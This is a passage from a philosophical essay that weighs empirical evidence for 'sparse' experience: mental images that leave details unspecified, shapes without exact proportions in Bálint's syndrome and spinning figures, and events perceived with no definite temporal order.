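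The fourth study compared non-commitment with vividness. People with more vivid images pictured slightly more of the properties, but the link was very weak. Ullman told Scientific American that some people call their image "super vivid, like real life" and then say they didn't bother with the colour of the ball. Others say they see no image at all but still answer that the ball was red.

In the last study, people had to describe each property in their own words. They could have written that they hadn't pictured it, but almost nobody did. For clothes, 99% gave a description. One person described a tight black shirt, light blue jeans ripped at the cuffs, and white Converse shoes with a red streak along the sole.

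Ullman accepts that people might have had these details in mind from the start, but thinks it more likely that they made sparse images and filled them in when asked. He compares this to confabulation, in which people sincerely report reasons or memories they have made up. Dijkstra adds that people probably do see the jeans and shoes in their mind's eye while describing them, even if they didn't at first. Their description would then be accurate, but of a newer image than the one the experimenters asked about.

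Both ways of asking could bias the answers. "What was the person wearing?" implies that the image included clothes, while a button marked "No, it was not" suggests that leaving them out is normal. The studies therefore don't measure exactly how often people leave out clothes, but they show that a question can easily add a detail to an image.

This matters for Yetter-Chappell's example of the man who walks into a bar. She says it seems "inevitable" that we imagine him as wearing something or wearing nothing, but by then she has already asked whether he is wearing a blue overcoat. That question may have led us to add clothes to the image. Berkeley's readers may likewise add a detail when they check whether their triangle has equal sides. Checking a mental image for a detail can supply that detail, just as turning your eyes towards something at the edge of your vision can supply its colour.

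### Missed details and missing details

Another possible explanation of the results is that people form complete images and overlook parts of them, just as they overlook parts of real scenes. Ullman and Kosslyn both suggested testing this by showing people real pictures very briefly and asking what they had seen. Ullman bet three nickels that the details people missed in the pictures would have little or nothing to do with the details they left out of their images.

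People don't seem to overlook details of their mental images for the same reasons that they overlook details of real pictures. If they did, the same properties should tend to go missing in both. *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention* reports three experiments with 3,895 people in total, and the first found no correlation between the properties missing from images and those overlooked in pictures.

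Someone could still claim that people form complete mental images but attend to them differently from pictures flashed in front of them, because they already know what they are trying to imagine but have to find out what a picture shows. But it's hard to see what evidence would support this claim. It resembles the suggestion that Yetter-Chappell's one-eyed aliens have their blind spots filled in but can't tell.

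The other experiments looked at how images develop over time. Participants first imagined the main people and objects and their relative positions, then added physical properties, and only then surface details such as colour and texture. The order stayed the same when the experimenters interrupted or constrained the process. This may explain why so many people leave out clothes. A man looks clothed largely because of surface colour and texture, so an image without these details contains little that would show his clothes.

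Two other studies also suggest that people build images gradually. In *The time course of visual image generation*, people heard a phrase naming a colour and an object, imagined the object for one to four seconds, and then compared their image with pictures from ten successive steps of an AI image generator. Longer imagining produced more vivid images, with the largest gain between one and two seconds. But every phrase named a colour, so we can't tell from this study whether people would otherwise have left colour out of their images. The generator's early pictures are also noisy rather than sparse, so someone who matches their image to one of them may have an unclear but fully specific image.

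*Gaze patterns during visual mental imagery reflect part-based generation* relies less on what people say about their images. It compared people's eye movements while they imagined pictures with their eye movements while they looked at pictures under two restrictions. One restriction let them see only a small window around the point where they were looking, so they had to take in the picture part by part. The other covered that point with a blank patch and left only the surroundings visible. The paper concludes that people generate mental images part by part too. That would explain how an image could be unfinished, but the parts that exist might still be fully detailed.

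### Scenes that don't fit together

Although people place objects early, they often don't fit them into one consistent layout. Arslan and Kominsky, in *Blind spots in the mind's eye* (2025), asked people to imagine short stories as vividly as they could. In one, a man looks out of a window and squints because the sun is in his eyes. Later his cat casts a long shadow onto the floor from a windowsill on the opposite side of the room, so the sun would have to be on both sides of the house at once.

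Only 2 of 15 people noticed the contradiction. In a second experiment, 2 of 23 did, and none of the 17 people who instead had to mark the sun's position on a map said that the story left it unsettled. Poor memory wasn't the main problem, because 18 of the 20 people who answered all eight questions about the story correctly still missed the contradiction.

*Incoherent mental imagery* (2026) repeated the test with more people and a story that described the positions of objects more directly. Only 35 of 100 people noticed that a couch had appeared where there had been an open door. When the experimenters made the descriptions less direct, the share who noticed fell to 11%. Instructions to read carefully, or to imagine the room from above, made no difference. In the later experiments, people rated the vividness of their images at about 4 out of 5 on average, but those who gave higher ratings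 were no better at spotting the error.

These stories were about 200 words long, so readers may have moved the couch in their minds without comparing its new position with the old one. In that case, each image could have been coherent while it lasted. Arslan and Kominsky suggest instead that a mental image may often be several fairly independent patches that only seem to form a whole.

A patchwork of this kind could leave out the man's clothes without any of the experience being sparse. Suppose you picture a hand hitting a ball, then a table, then a face. Each patch might have exact shapes and colours but not include his coat, just as a close-up photograph of his hand might not. Harvard Gazette's *Cognitive scientist explains how we see what isn't real* (2026) quotes Ullman as saying that our imaginations are "patchwork and fuzzy and not filled in". Only "not filled in" is much like sparseness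 in Yetter-Chappell's sense. A patchwork has missing parts, and fuzziness may be just blur, but an object that isn't filled in is present in the image and lacks some property it ought to have.

### Placing objects without drawing them

Ullman's explanation, which he says goes beyond the data, starts from how video games work. To create a scene in which someone knocks a ball off a table, an engineer would first make a set of objects, give them sizes and positions, and specify how they move. The game can calculate where the ball will land from this information, even if the engineer leaves the ball's colour blank. Drawing the scene on the screen, known as rendering, is a separate step.

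Ullman thinks imagination also has two streams, one physical and one perceptual. The physical stream tracks objects, their sizes and their movements, and we can use it to answer many questions that seem to require an image. The perceptual stream renders a visual image only when we need one. This would explain why people usually imagine where things are but often leave out their colours and textures.

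Kosslyn's theory contains a similar division, though he was on the other side of the imagery debate. As *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* explains, he distinguishes spatial images, which contain the location, size and orientation of things, from visual images, which also require stored information about shape. Unlike Ullman, he thinks even spatial images are at least partly laid out like the space they represent. But on both theories, you could know where the ball is without having a visual image of it.

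If Ullman is right, someone who says that the man's clothes were not part of their image may mean several things. They may have rendered nothing and only have a record of a man, a room and a ball, which is a thought with gaps in it, like the opening of the joke. They may have rendered a rough outline like the stick figure in the square marked "bar", which has an exact colour and thickness, as any drawing does. Or they may have had an experience in which a human body was visually present but its surface had no particular look, clothed or unclothed, and only this would be sensory sparseness.

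Some people see no image but still say that the ball was red, which suggests that the first possibility is common. They have decided the ball's colour without picturing it, so an answer about "my mental image" may describe the scene a person has in mind instead. The weak link with vividness also supports this. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) describes a brain study that ties mental imagery closely to higher-level systems that interpret perception, rather than treating it as strictly sensory.

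But this can't be the full explanation for everyone. Scientific American notes that people's pupils respond when they imagine light and dark things, and that imagery engages some of the same neurons as seeing. Someone who reports an image as vivid as real life but says the ball had no colour probably formed some sensory image. These people are the best candidates for sensory sparseness, but the researchers didn't ask them whether the ball looked grey, looked coloured without being any particular colour, or had no visual appearance at all.

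Asking people now might only produce more confabulation, so a less direct test would be better. The philosopher and psychologist Jorge Morales suggests asking people to imagine a lamp and measuring their pupils to see whether they imagined it on or off. A pupil response in people who say they didn't imagine it either way would suggest that their image had a brightness they didn't report. He also suggests priming, in which imagining one thing affects how people judge the next thing they see. If imagining the ball made people quicker to recognise round shapes but didn't affect how they judged any colour, including grey, that would be some evidence that they had visually imagined a shape without a colour. It still wouldn't prove that the experience felt that way.

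Thompson (2007), in *Representationalism and the phenomenology of mental imagery*, thinks that when we visualise something we mentally simulate an experience of seeing it, rather than form an inner picture. If mental images were inner pictures, a visual shape without a colour would seem absurd, because a picture needs some contrast to show an edge. A simulation can leave out parts of what it simulates, just as a child can pretend to drink tea without pretending that it is hot or cold. Thompson's view makes the third possibility easier to accept, but Yetter-Chappell would still need evidence that the simulated seeing feels visual when the colour is missing.

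For now, non-commitment helps her more by weakening an objection than by providing an example. If most people can imagine a person without settling what the person is wearing, then the fact that an image seems to have to show someone as clothed or unclothed is a poor reason to think that every image must.

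## Seeing things without exact places or shapes

People who picture a man without picturing what he is wearing usually still picture where he is standing. Places and shapes seem harder to leave out than colours, because an image needs some layout before it has any surfaces to colour. Yetter-Chappell thinks experience can leave places and shapes unspecified too. She begins with figures that move too fast for people to judge their shapes, then tries to construct the triangle that Berkeley could not imagine.

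### Spinning angles

Most people can easily tell a 60° angle from a 90° one. In 2008, Gillian Kennedy, Harold Orbach and colleagues studied how well people judge moving angles. Yetter-Chappell reports that when an angle rotated 2.5 times a second, people could tell it from an angle 40° different only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing between two answers. She adds that the brain temporarily blocks some spatial processing while it processes motion. As with the water bottle, she infers that people consciously see the figure but that their experience specifies its angle only within some range.

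People might also score low because they see an exact angle each time, but often the wrong one. Suppose they compare two such glimpses and their errors follow a bell curve. A score of 75% for a 40° difference would then require errors with a standard deviation of about 42°. If these errors were in the experience itself, a 60° angle would look narrower than 18° or wider than 102° in about a third of glimpses, and someone watching the figure spin should see its corner open and close dramatically. A corner that looked steady but no particular size would fit sparse experience better. But the errors could also arise later, when people remember or compare what they saw, so we can't tell from the score alone how the angle looked.

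Motion can make people see a definite shape that isn't there. In *Motion induced distortion of shape*, a moving background made some parts of a briefly flashed figure appear to shift more than others, so even squares, circles and letters looked distorted. The spinning angle is itself moving, so the same effect may not occur, but an experience of a definite, wrong angle would not be sparse.

Smear is another possibility. At 2.5 turns a second, each arm of the angle sweeps through 90° in a tenth of a second. If vision blended everything it received over that time, each arm would become a wide fan, and the fans of two arms 60° apart would overlap. The angle would be hard to judge, but the experience would still have an exact shade at every point, like a long-exposure photograph. *Motion Perception Human Psychophysics* (2013), a review, attributes motion smear to some visual cells collecting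 light along a moving path rather than from a fixed spot.

People probably see more than a smear, though. In *Selecting the Appropriate Speed for Rotational Elements in Human-Machine Interfaces*, people judged how fast icons were rotating, and faster icons looked faster up to 1,440° per second. An angle that makes 2.5 turns a second rotates at only 900° per second. So people can presumably see it turning and have some idea how fast, which supports Yetter-Chappell's claim that they consciously see the figure.

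Her claim about the brain needs qualifying, because rapid change can also help people see form. *Investigating the Interaction Between Form and Motion Processing* describes an experiment with Glass patterns, which are fields of dot pairs that line up to suggest an overall form. The researchers showed sequences of different patterns that shared a form. People detected the form most easily in sequences with the largest number of different patterns, apparently because the brain added up the evidence across them. But the dot pairs kept pointing the same way, while the arms of a spinning angle constantly change direction. The brain could add up evidence about the angle only if it registered the size of the corner separately from the direction of its arms.

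The spinning angle may therefore be an example of sparse shape, and it would leave open a far wider range than the fractions of a millimetre in Stazicker's argument. For the example to be convincing, researchers would need to ask people how the angle looks as well as which angle it is.

### Objects without places

A rare kind of brain damage provides a more dramatic case, which Yetter-Chappell doesn't discuss. The Hungarian physician Rezső Bálint described it in 1909. His patient was an engineer who, according to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, had normal sharpness of sight, strength and dexterity but couldn't assemble models because he couldn't shift his focus from one place to another. After the patient's death, doctors found damage to both parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. In *The enigma of Bálint's syndrome*, Chechlacz and Humphreys (2014) list the main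 symptoms: patients have trouble seeing more than one object at a time (simultanagnosia), miss when they reach for things they can see, and struggle to direct their gaze.

The patient R.M. was one of the most severe cases. Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, reports that he couldn't say where an object was even while he was staring at it. *A world unglued* adds that he was as bad at judging an object's position relative to other objects as he was at judging its position on the screen. He could still recognise shapes and colours fairly well, but he often combined them wrongly. Shown a yellow square and a blue triangle, he might report a yellow triangle.

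Treccani attributes to the philosopher John Searle the view that it is logically impossible to see an object without seeing it somewhere, and cites the philosopher John Campbell for the broader idea that space and consciousness have a special relation. Location is also important in the psychologist Anne Treisman's feature integration theory. In the original version, the visual system first registers features such as colour and tilt separately. Attention then selects a location and joins the features found there into one object, and only joined features reach consciousness.

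It's not obvious how this theory should describe R.M.'s yellow triangle. Treccani's summary of the original theory classes such mistaken combinations as conscious even though the processing of location is impaired. If that is right, R.M. consciously saw something whose place his brain had not properly worked out. This still leaves several possibilities for what his experience was like:

- The triangle looked as though it was at an exact place, but the wrong one, or one that kept changing.
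- It looked as though it was where it really was, but he couldn't use this to answer questions.
- It looked as though it was somewhere, but nowhere in particular.
- It had no apparent location at all.

An experience of the triangle would be sparse about location only if the triangle seemed to be somewhere but nowhere in particular. If the triangle didn't seem to be anywhere, the experience would lack any location, general or exact, just as a pang of anxiety lacks colour.

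There is some evidence that people can consciously see a thing in the wrong place. Patients with unilateral neglect, who fail to attend to one side of space after brain damage, sometimes perceive things on that side as being on the other. There is also evidence that people with brain damage can register places they can't report. Treccani and colleagues asked a neglect patient to respond to the colour of a central target while another coloured item appeared to its left or right. The second item's colour and side both affected how quickly the patient responded, even when the patient was unaware of it. Treccani says that studies of Bálint patients have found similar effects. But these effects came from items the patients didn't consciously see, so they don't show that R.M. experienced the objects he did see as having a place.

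His inability to answer can't settle the matter either, just as a dreamer's inability to count a tiger's stripes can't. A patient in *Seeing without a Scene* gave a slightly more revealing answer when a doctor in a white coat held up a comb. She reported "a comb and a jacket, that kind of thing", but couldn't make sense of how they went together. She may have seen both objects without seeing one as in front of the other. Or she may have seen one and then the other, each in a definite place, and failed to combine them.

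Treccani tentatively concludes that an object may reach consciousness only if attention ties its features to a location. Even if this is true of human brains, it doesn't support Searle's stronger claim that any other arrangement is logically impossible. Treccani finds that claim intuitive because we can imagine colourless objects but can hardly imagine objects outside space. But Berkeley reported that he couldn't imagine a hand without a colour, so what people think they can imagine seems a poor guide to whether Searle is right.

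R.M.'s case also shows that a person can recognise a shape without being able to say where it is. To recognise a triangle, his brain must have registered how its sides were related. Treccani describes the proposal that the brain keeps several spatial maps, and that this kind of damage spares the ones for the structure of individual objects. R.M. may thus have experienced a triangle's exact shape without an exact place, whereas Yetter-Chappell needs an experience that leaves the shape itself unspecified.

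### The triangle from three dots

Her quick argument is that if an experience can leave open where things are from left to right, it could present three dots at exact heights while leaving their horizontal positions open. Joining three dots with lines makes a triangle, so an experience could also present a triangle while leaving its proportions open.

Yetter-Chappell herself thinks this conclusion is premature. An experience of a triangle must include three straight sides that meet at the corners, not just three dots. If a corner has no exact place, it's unclear how the points along the sides could be in line with it.

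Bálint patients who are shown a large shape made of separate small shapes tend to see the small ones, and *Hierarchical processing in Balint's syndrome* notes that some patients miss the large one completely. If vision fails to relate separate parts to one another, a person can see the parts without seeing any overall figure.

For example, suppose corner B is at (0, 0) and corner C is at (4, 0). Corner A is at a height of 2√3, or about 3.46, but the experience leaves its horizontal position open anywhere from −2 to 4. The last column of the table gives the horizontal position of the midpoint of side AC if that side is straight.

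| Horizontal position of A | Kind of triangle | Midpoint of AC |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Isosceles | 1 |
| 0 | Scalene | 2 |
| 2 | Equilateral | 3 |
| 4 | Scalene | 4 |

Almost every position in the range gives a scalene triangle. But because the range also includes an isosceles and an equilateral one, the experience doesn't present the triangle as any of the three kinds.

Now suppose the experience specifies each point separately, as a computer screen specifies each pixel. It leaves A open between −2 and 4, and the midpoint of AC open between 1 and 4. Each range is right on its own, but together they allow A to be at −2 while the midpoint is at 4. The side would then run a long way to the right from A and turn straight down to C. Because the experience allows this bent side, it would not be of a triangle.

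The problem disappears if the experience specifies the relation between the points instead. If *a* is the horizontal position of A, the midpoint of AC has to be at (*a* + 4)/2. More generally, the point on AC at height *h* has to be at

4 + (*a* − 4) × *h*/(2√3).

Only *a* is left open, and every point on the side depends on it. The side is straight wherever A is within its range. The same is true of side AB, where the point at height *h* must be at horizontal position *a* × *h*/(2√3).

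So a description can, without contradiction, specify that a figure has three straight sides and leave its proportions open, as the formula does. But a formula isn't an experience of a triangle, and Berkeley could accept that descriptions leave things out. Yetter-Chappell needs an experience in which a line looks straight even though it has no exact direction.

This triangle is also much less sparse than the one Locke described. Its base is always 4 and its height is always 2√3, so its area is always 4√3. If the experience let A be anywhere above the base, at any height, the range would include every shape a triangle can have.

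The rest of the scene causes a further problem. Suppose the triangle is white on a black background, and consider the spot at 1.5 across and halfway up. This spot is outside the triangle and should look black if A is at −2, but it is inside and should look white if A is at 2. An experience that leaves A's position open must therefore also leave the spot's colour open, and the only options are black and white. Block objects to this sort of list, since nothing looks black-or-white.

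Yetter-Chappell could answer that the experience doesn't assign colours to spots. It might present a white triangle against black without presenting any particular place as white, so no spot would have a list of colours. But then a sparse triangle couldn't simply appear in a visual field like ours, where each place seems to have its own colour. A mind that had this experience would also need to experience colour and space differently from us, at least around the open corner.

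### Points or lines

Yetter-Chappell thinks the triangle seems impossible partly because we picture experience as a screen of pixels. The brain doesn't process vision that way beyond the first layer of the retina. She cites cells in the visual cortex that respond to bars of a particular orientation, and others that respond to convex or concave curves. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the orientation-sensitive cells in cats in 1959. If experience is similar, its basic elements may be lines, curves and edges rather than points. The straightness of AC could then be basic, and a point on AC, such as "the point halfway up", would be only an abstraction from the line.

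Orientation cells are an awkward example for Yetter-Chappell's purpose. In the worked example, AC is tilted 30° from the horizontal when A is at −2 and is vertical when A is at 4, so an experience of the sparse triangle can't specify an exact tilt for AC. But these cells respond to tilt. If an experience specified the exact tilts of all three sides, it would also fix the triangle's angles and proportions, leaving only its size and place open. So she needs elements that are straight without having an exact tilt, and replacing points with oriented lines doesn't provide them.

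Each orientation cell responds to a range of tilts, but the brain can work out a more exact tilt by comparing cells that respond most to different ones, much as it gets many hues from three types of cone. A mind that couldn't make these comparisons might register a line's tilt only roughly. It would also need some way to register that the line was straight, whatever its tilt. Nothing obviously rules out such a mind, but the cells in a cat's cortex are not a model of it.

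Curvature cells raise a similar difficulty, because the brain seems to code curves together with their places. Bell, Forsyth and colleagues, in *Global shape processing involves feature-selective and feature-agnostic coding mechanisms*, describe a proposal that the brain codes closed shapes by how curved each part is and by its direction from the centre. Dickinson, Bell and Badcock (2013), in *Near Their Thresholds for Detection, Shapes Are Discriminated by the Angular Separation*, tested people with circles whose outlines were very slightly wavy. People could tell two patterns apart just from a difference in the angle between neighbouring corners, measured from the centre. The sparse triangle leaves this angle unspecified, so it lacks something that human vision relies on to distinguish shapes.

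Human vision also uses more than lines to build shapes. *Bayesian integration of position and orientation cues in perception* describes experiments with moving figures made of small striped patches. The positions of the patches could suggest one shape while the directions of their stripes suggested another. People relied more on whichever cue they could see more reliably, and when the stripes pointed in random directions, people could largely ignore them and use the positions. This suggests that a mind with a poor sense of place would rely more on orientation, but not that it could perceive shapes from orientation alone.

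Yetter-Chappell's other example is the Kanizsa triangle. It consists of three black disks, each with a wedge cut out, arranged so that the wedges face one another. Most people see a white triangle covering parts of the disks, with edges that continue across the blank space between them. The image has no edges in that space, so the brain must construct them.

The triangle it constructs, though, has definite corners and proportions. Carrigan, Palmer and Kellman (2016) distinguish two traditions of explaining how vision completes shapes like this. Local accounts hold that the visual system extends visible edges along a smooth path. The edges of the wedges have exact directions, so the completed sides would too. Global accounts hold that the visual system produces whichever overall figure is simplest or most regular. If ours worked this way and received the triangle with the open corner, it might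 put A at 2 and produce an equilateral triangle. On either account, human vision tends to supply an exact shape rather than leave it open.

Research on babies gives better support to the idea that a mind can register one property of a shape without the others. Dillon (2020), in *Infants' sensitivity to shape changes in 2D visual forms*, reports that when babies saw open figures turned in many different directions, they noticed changes in the relative lengths of the lines but not changes in the angle between them. The study used open figures because the relative lengths of a triangle's sides fix its angles, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a baby is responding to. The result shows that responses to shape can depend on length and not on angle, though the babies may have seen exact angles and ignored them. A mind that encoded only relative length would have no exact angle to include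 in its experience.

Even an ideal set of line cells would tell us only how the brain processes shape. Yetter-Chappell concedes that experience might still work like a computer screen. This possibility is worth taking seriously because some of the patients Treccani describes join lines and angles into shapes, and complete partly hidden figures, without being aware of the figures at all. If the brain can assemble shapes from lines without any experience of the shapes, this process can't by itself show that lines are the basic elements of experience.

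This doesn't refute her, because her argument only requires that some mind's experience could consist of something other than independent points, even if human experience doesn't consist of lines. The brain evidence makes it look less natural to assume that experience consists of independent points, and the formula shows that a straight side doesn't require an exact corner. Someone who still denies that the triangle is possible would have to explain why a relation between places can't be part of how an experience feels unless the places are exact too.

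## Events experienced without a definite order

If an experience can present a side as straight without giving its corner an exact place, perhaps it can also present two events as happening at different times without presenting either as first. Yetter-Chappell finds this the strangest kind of sparseness she considers, and calls her argument for it the most tentative. We usually see lightning before we hear thunder, though we may experience both at once if the storm is very close. She asks whether some creature could experience the flash and the boom as happening at different times, but with neither coming first.

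She introduces the idea by imagining that there is "no fact of the matter" about whether the flash and the boom felt simultaneous or successive. This wording is a bit misleading, because on her view everything about a sparse experience is settled. It would definitely present them as apart in time and definitely not present an order.

She also mentions a milder case, in which the flash seems to come before the boom but not by any particular amount. The experience might specify only that the boom comes between 5 and 20 milliseconds after the flash. This is an unbroken range, like Stazicker's ranges of length, and his argument applies here too, because our senses don't respond to differences of a billionth of a second.

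An experience with no order would have to allow the interval *d* to be either between 2 and 20 ms or between −20 and −2 ms, but not near zero, where the events would be simultaneous. That looks like "red or green, but nothing in between", the kind of list that Block's objection rules out. The best reply is probably that the experience presents the size of the gap without its direction. "Between 2 and 20 ms apart" is a single range, just as two towns can be 5 to 10 miles apart whichever is further north. So Yetter-Chappell needs a mind that can register that two events happened at different times but not which came first.

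### Noticing a gap and noticing an order

Psychologists separately measure the smallest gap at which people perceive two stimuli as non-simultaneous and the smallest gap at which they perceive which came first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Time Perception* calls these the fusion threshold and the order threshold. In 1961, Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick found that people could tell they were hearing two sounds rather than one with a gap of only 2 ms, but needed about 20 ms to say reliably which came first.

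Yetter-Chappell relies on the philosopher Barry Dainton's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)*. Dainton puts the fusion threshold, the gap below which two stimuli are experienced as one, at about 2–3 ms for hearing, 10 ms for touch and 20 ms for sight. He puts the order threshold, the gap needed to tell which stimulus came first, at about 30 ms for all three. Between the two thresholds, he says, people experience two stimuli in an indistinct order. Yetter-Chappell infers that these results, taken at face value, show we already have very brief experiences without an order.

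Other results are less consistent. *Temporal mechanisms of multimodal binding* (2009) found fusion thresholds of roughly 5 ms for hearing, 15 ms for sight, and 75 ms for a sound paired with a flash. *Event timing in human vision* (Arstila, Georgescu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier figures of 20–30 ms for touch, 50–60 ms for sight, and over 100 ms across the senses.

The shortest gap at which people can tell which of two events came first depends heavily on practice. Efron (1973), in *Conservation of temporal information by perceptual systems*, notes that Hirsh and Sherrick's threshold of 20 ms came from trained people, and that untrained people needed about 60 ms. In an experiment by Broadbent and Ladefoged, the threshold started above 150 ms and fell steeply as people got used to the task.

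| Pair of stimuli | Gap at which people notice a difference in time | Gap at which trained people can say which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Two sounds | 2–5 ms | about 20 ms |
| Two touches | 10–30 ms | about 20 ms |
| Two flashes | 15–60 ms | about 20 ms |
| A sound and a flash | 75 ms to over 100 ms | about 20 ms |

Only in hearing is there a clear range of intervals at which people can tell that two events are not simultaneous but cannot tell which came first. For a sound and a flash, the threshold for telling the order is lower than the threshold for noticing that they are not simultaneous, as if trained people could say which came first while still experiencing the two as simultaneous.

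The fusion and order thresholds aren't on the same scale. Researchers usually set the fusion threshold at the gap between two events where people answer "simultaneous" half the time, and the order threshold at the gap where they name the right order 75% of the time. Arstila and colleagues say that both cut-offs are conventions and that comparing the resulting numbers is largely meaningless. If so, we can't find a range of gaps where events seem separate but unordered just by subtracting one threshold from the other.

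Arstila's group showed 34 students two bars, either side by side or one above the other. In some sessions they asked whether the bars appeared simultaneously, and in others which appeared first. The bars faded in over about 40 ms so that the students wouldn't see a single bar jump across the screen and work out the order from its direction.

| Arrangement and gap | Said "not simultaneous" | Named the right order |
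|---|---|---|
| Side by side, 25 ms | 39% | 66% |
| Side by side, 50 ms | 91% | 90% |
| One above the other, 25 ms | 31% | 63% |
| One above the other, 50 ms | 88% | 85% |

If people know the order on a share *q* of trials and guess on the rest, half of their guesses will be right, so they will be correct on *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 of all trials. A score of 66% therefore means that *q* is about 32%. The students also said "not simultaneous" on about 11% of trials with no gap. If we correct for this in a similar way, they noticed the 25 ms gap between the side-by-side bars on about 31% of trials. So they seem to have known the order about as often as they noticed the gap.

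For bars one above the other, with a gap of 50 ms, the same calculation gives 87% for noticing the gap and 71% for knowing the order. So people may sometimes have noticed the gap without knowing the order. But the two figures still differ by about 10 percentage points at 100 ms, when the order should have been obvious, so much of the difference at 50 ms may come from people pressing the wrong key. The calculation is crude, since people can be half sure of an answer. Still, these results do little to support Yetter-Chappell's case for sight, and her case rests mainly on hearing.

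### What people hear at two milliseconds

At the shortest intervals in the window for hearing, people may not experience two events at all. Dainton describes a 2003 experiment by Susan Pockett in which people could distinguish a single click from a pair 2 ms apart, but only began to hear two distinct sounds when the clicks were 10–20 ms apart. At 2 ms, the pair might just have sounded a little longer or harsher than one click. The shortest detectable gap also depends on the type of sound, and *Perceiving temporal structure within and between the senses* puts it at 2–3 ms for clicks and noise but 6–17 ms for pure tones.

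Efron's own experiment shows that people can detect a difference in timing through a change in quality. He played two very short tones of different pitch, starting as little as 2 ms apart, to two highly trained listeners. They heard a single sound, like a two-note chord, and couldn't say which note came first. But they could tell the low-high pair from the high-low pair, because the second note stood out more. When the pitches were far enough apart, the listeners were right more than 75% of the time even at 2 ms. Efron found similar effects with coloured lights and vibrations on a fingertip.

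The listeners' brains had kept information about the order, but the listeners experienced it as the balance between two notes in a chord. If they heard only one event, they can't have heard two events in no order. Babkoff and Sutton (1963), in *Perception of Temporal Order and Loudness Judgments for Dichotic Clicks*, provide further evidence that people use such cues. They played a click to each ear, studied the effect of a loudness cue, and found a range over which people got worse at judging the order as the gap between the clicks grew. This makes sense if people were judging partly by loudness, but it would be strange if they just heard the order more clearly at longer gaps.

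The upper part of the window is more promising. If people hear two distinct sounds when they are 10–20 ms apart, but untrained people can't order them until they are about 60 ms apart, then at intervals in between, untrained people hear two sounds but can't say which came first. They might still experience an order that they can't report, much as Block thinks people experience letters they can't name. The effects of practice make this possibility hard to rule out. When someone's threshold falls from 150 ms to 20 ms, they may have begun to experience an order that was missing before, or they may have learned to name an order they already heard.

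### One mechanism or two

The simplest way for a brain to judge the timing of two events would be to subtract the arrival time of one signal from that of the other. A large enough difference would mean that the events weren't simultaneous, and its sign would show which came first. A brain that worked like this would be unlikely to experience a gap between events without also experiencing their order.

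Some evidence suggests that human brains don't work like this. In *Perceptual-learning evidence for separate processing of asynchrony and order tasks* (2006), listeners practised for about an hour a day over six to eight days, one group detecting that two tones didn't start together and another saying which started first. Each group improved more than untrained listeners on its own task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the other task. *Spatiotemporal Processing in Crossmodal Interactions for Perception of the External World* reports that crossing your hands makes you worse at judging which hand was touched first. Arstila and colleagues cite this as an effect that seems to occur mainly in judgments of order rather than simultaneity.

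The brain may not have a single mechanism for judging order. Dainton suggests that the senses may share one, because their thresholds for detecting order are similar. But Alais and Cass (2010), in *Multisensory Perceptual Learning of Temporal Order*, found that training people for ten days to judge whether a sound or a flash came first helped them order two flashes but not two sounds.

Grush (2016), in *On the temporal character of temporal experience*, describes a simple circuit that could detect whether two events are simultaneous without tracking when each occurred. A neuron receives signals from two places on the retina and fires only if both arrive together. If other cells registered two flashes but this neuron stayed silent, the brain would have evidence that the flashes happened at different times, but no evidence from this circuit about which came first. This is the kind of mechanism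 Yetter-Chappell needs. Human brains also have ways of detecting order, but a simpler mind might lack them.

### Sounds in a loop

A better human example, which Yetter-Chappell doesn't discuss, involves much longer gaps. In *Auditory sequence*, Warren, Obusek and colleagues (1969) played people four successive sounds, such as hisses, buzzes and tones. People heard every sound, but the order "remained frustratingly elusive", even when each sound lasted longer than a typical speech sound or a note in a melody. The sounds repeated in a loop, and half the listeners could judge the order correctly only once each sound lasted about 700 ms (as reported by Bregman and Campbell, 1971), which is too long for anyone to mistake the sounds for a chord.

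Bregman and Campbell connect this to how a rapid sequence of tones can seem to split into separate streams. They argue that listeners perceive patterns only among sounds in the same stream. You might hear the order of the high notes and the order of the low notes without hearing which high notes came before which low ones.

This suggests a weaker kind of sparseness, in which only some events lack an order relative to each other. The same could happen across the senses. Suppose you hear three sounds and see two flashes, each set in a definite order, but experience no order between any sound and any flash. There are ten ways to fit the flashes among the sounds without changing either sequence, and your experience would be compatible with all of them. Mathematicians call this a partial order, and it involves no contradiction. In humans, though, the evidence for it comes from streams within hearing.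 The thresholds for sounds paired with flashes suggest that people often experience a sound and a flash as simultaneous rather than in no order.

People who struggle to name the order of sounds in a repeating loop may still experience that order. Warren and Byrnes (1975), in *Temporal discrimination of recycled tonal sequences*, played repeating sequences of four tones to untrained listeners, who found it much easier to match sequences with the same order than to name the relative pitches of successive tones. The order evidently affected what they could recognise. They may have heard the order without being able to name it, or they may have recognised each sequence by its overall sound, as Efron's listeners recognised their chords.

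### Where experienced order comes from

Whether an experience can leave the order of events open also depends on how we experience time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes three main views, for which Phillips, in *The significance of temporal experience*, uses Dainton's names. On the cinematic view, consciousness is confined to a moment and we are never directly aware of change. On the retentional view, consciousness is momentary but its contents can include change. On the extensional view, consciousness is itself spread over time.

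On the cinematic view, experience is a series of snapshots. If the flash and the boom are in the same snapshot, they should seem simultaneous. If they are in different snapshots, the snapshots come in an order, but no single experience contains both events. To experience them as apart but unordered, you would need a snapshot that somehow represented its contents as not simultaneous. This resembles Francis Crick and Christof Koch's suggestion that we experience motion as if it were painted onto each snapshot, which makes the idea less odd.

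The retentional view is more compatible with experiencing events in no definite order. It holds that a very brief experience can represent a longer stretch of time, so the order of events is part of what the experience represents. A representation can leave out that order, just as a diary can record that two letters arrived on different days but not which came first. For this to be sensory sparseness, the events would also have to feel separated in time.

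On some retentional theories, each event you are aware of seems to be a particular distance in the past, so you can't experience two events as happening at different times without one seeming more recent. Grush's theory avoids this at short timescales. He thinks that within about 200 ms, experience doesn't represent events as past, present or future, but only as earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another. An experience built from such relations could represent two events as not simultaneous without representing which came first, although Grush takes no stand on whether experience at this scale is determinate.

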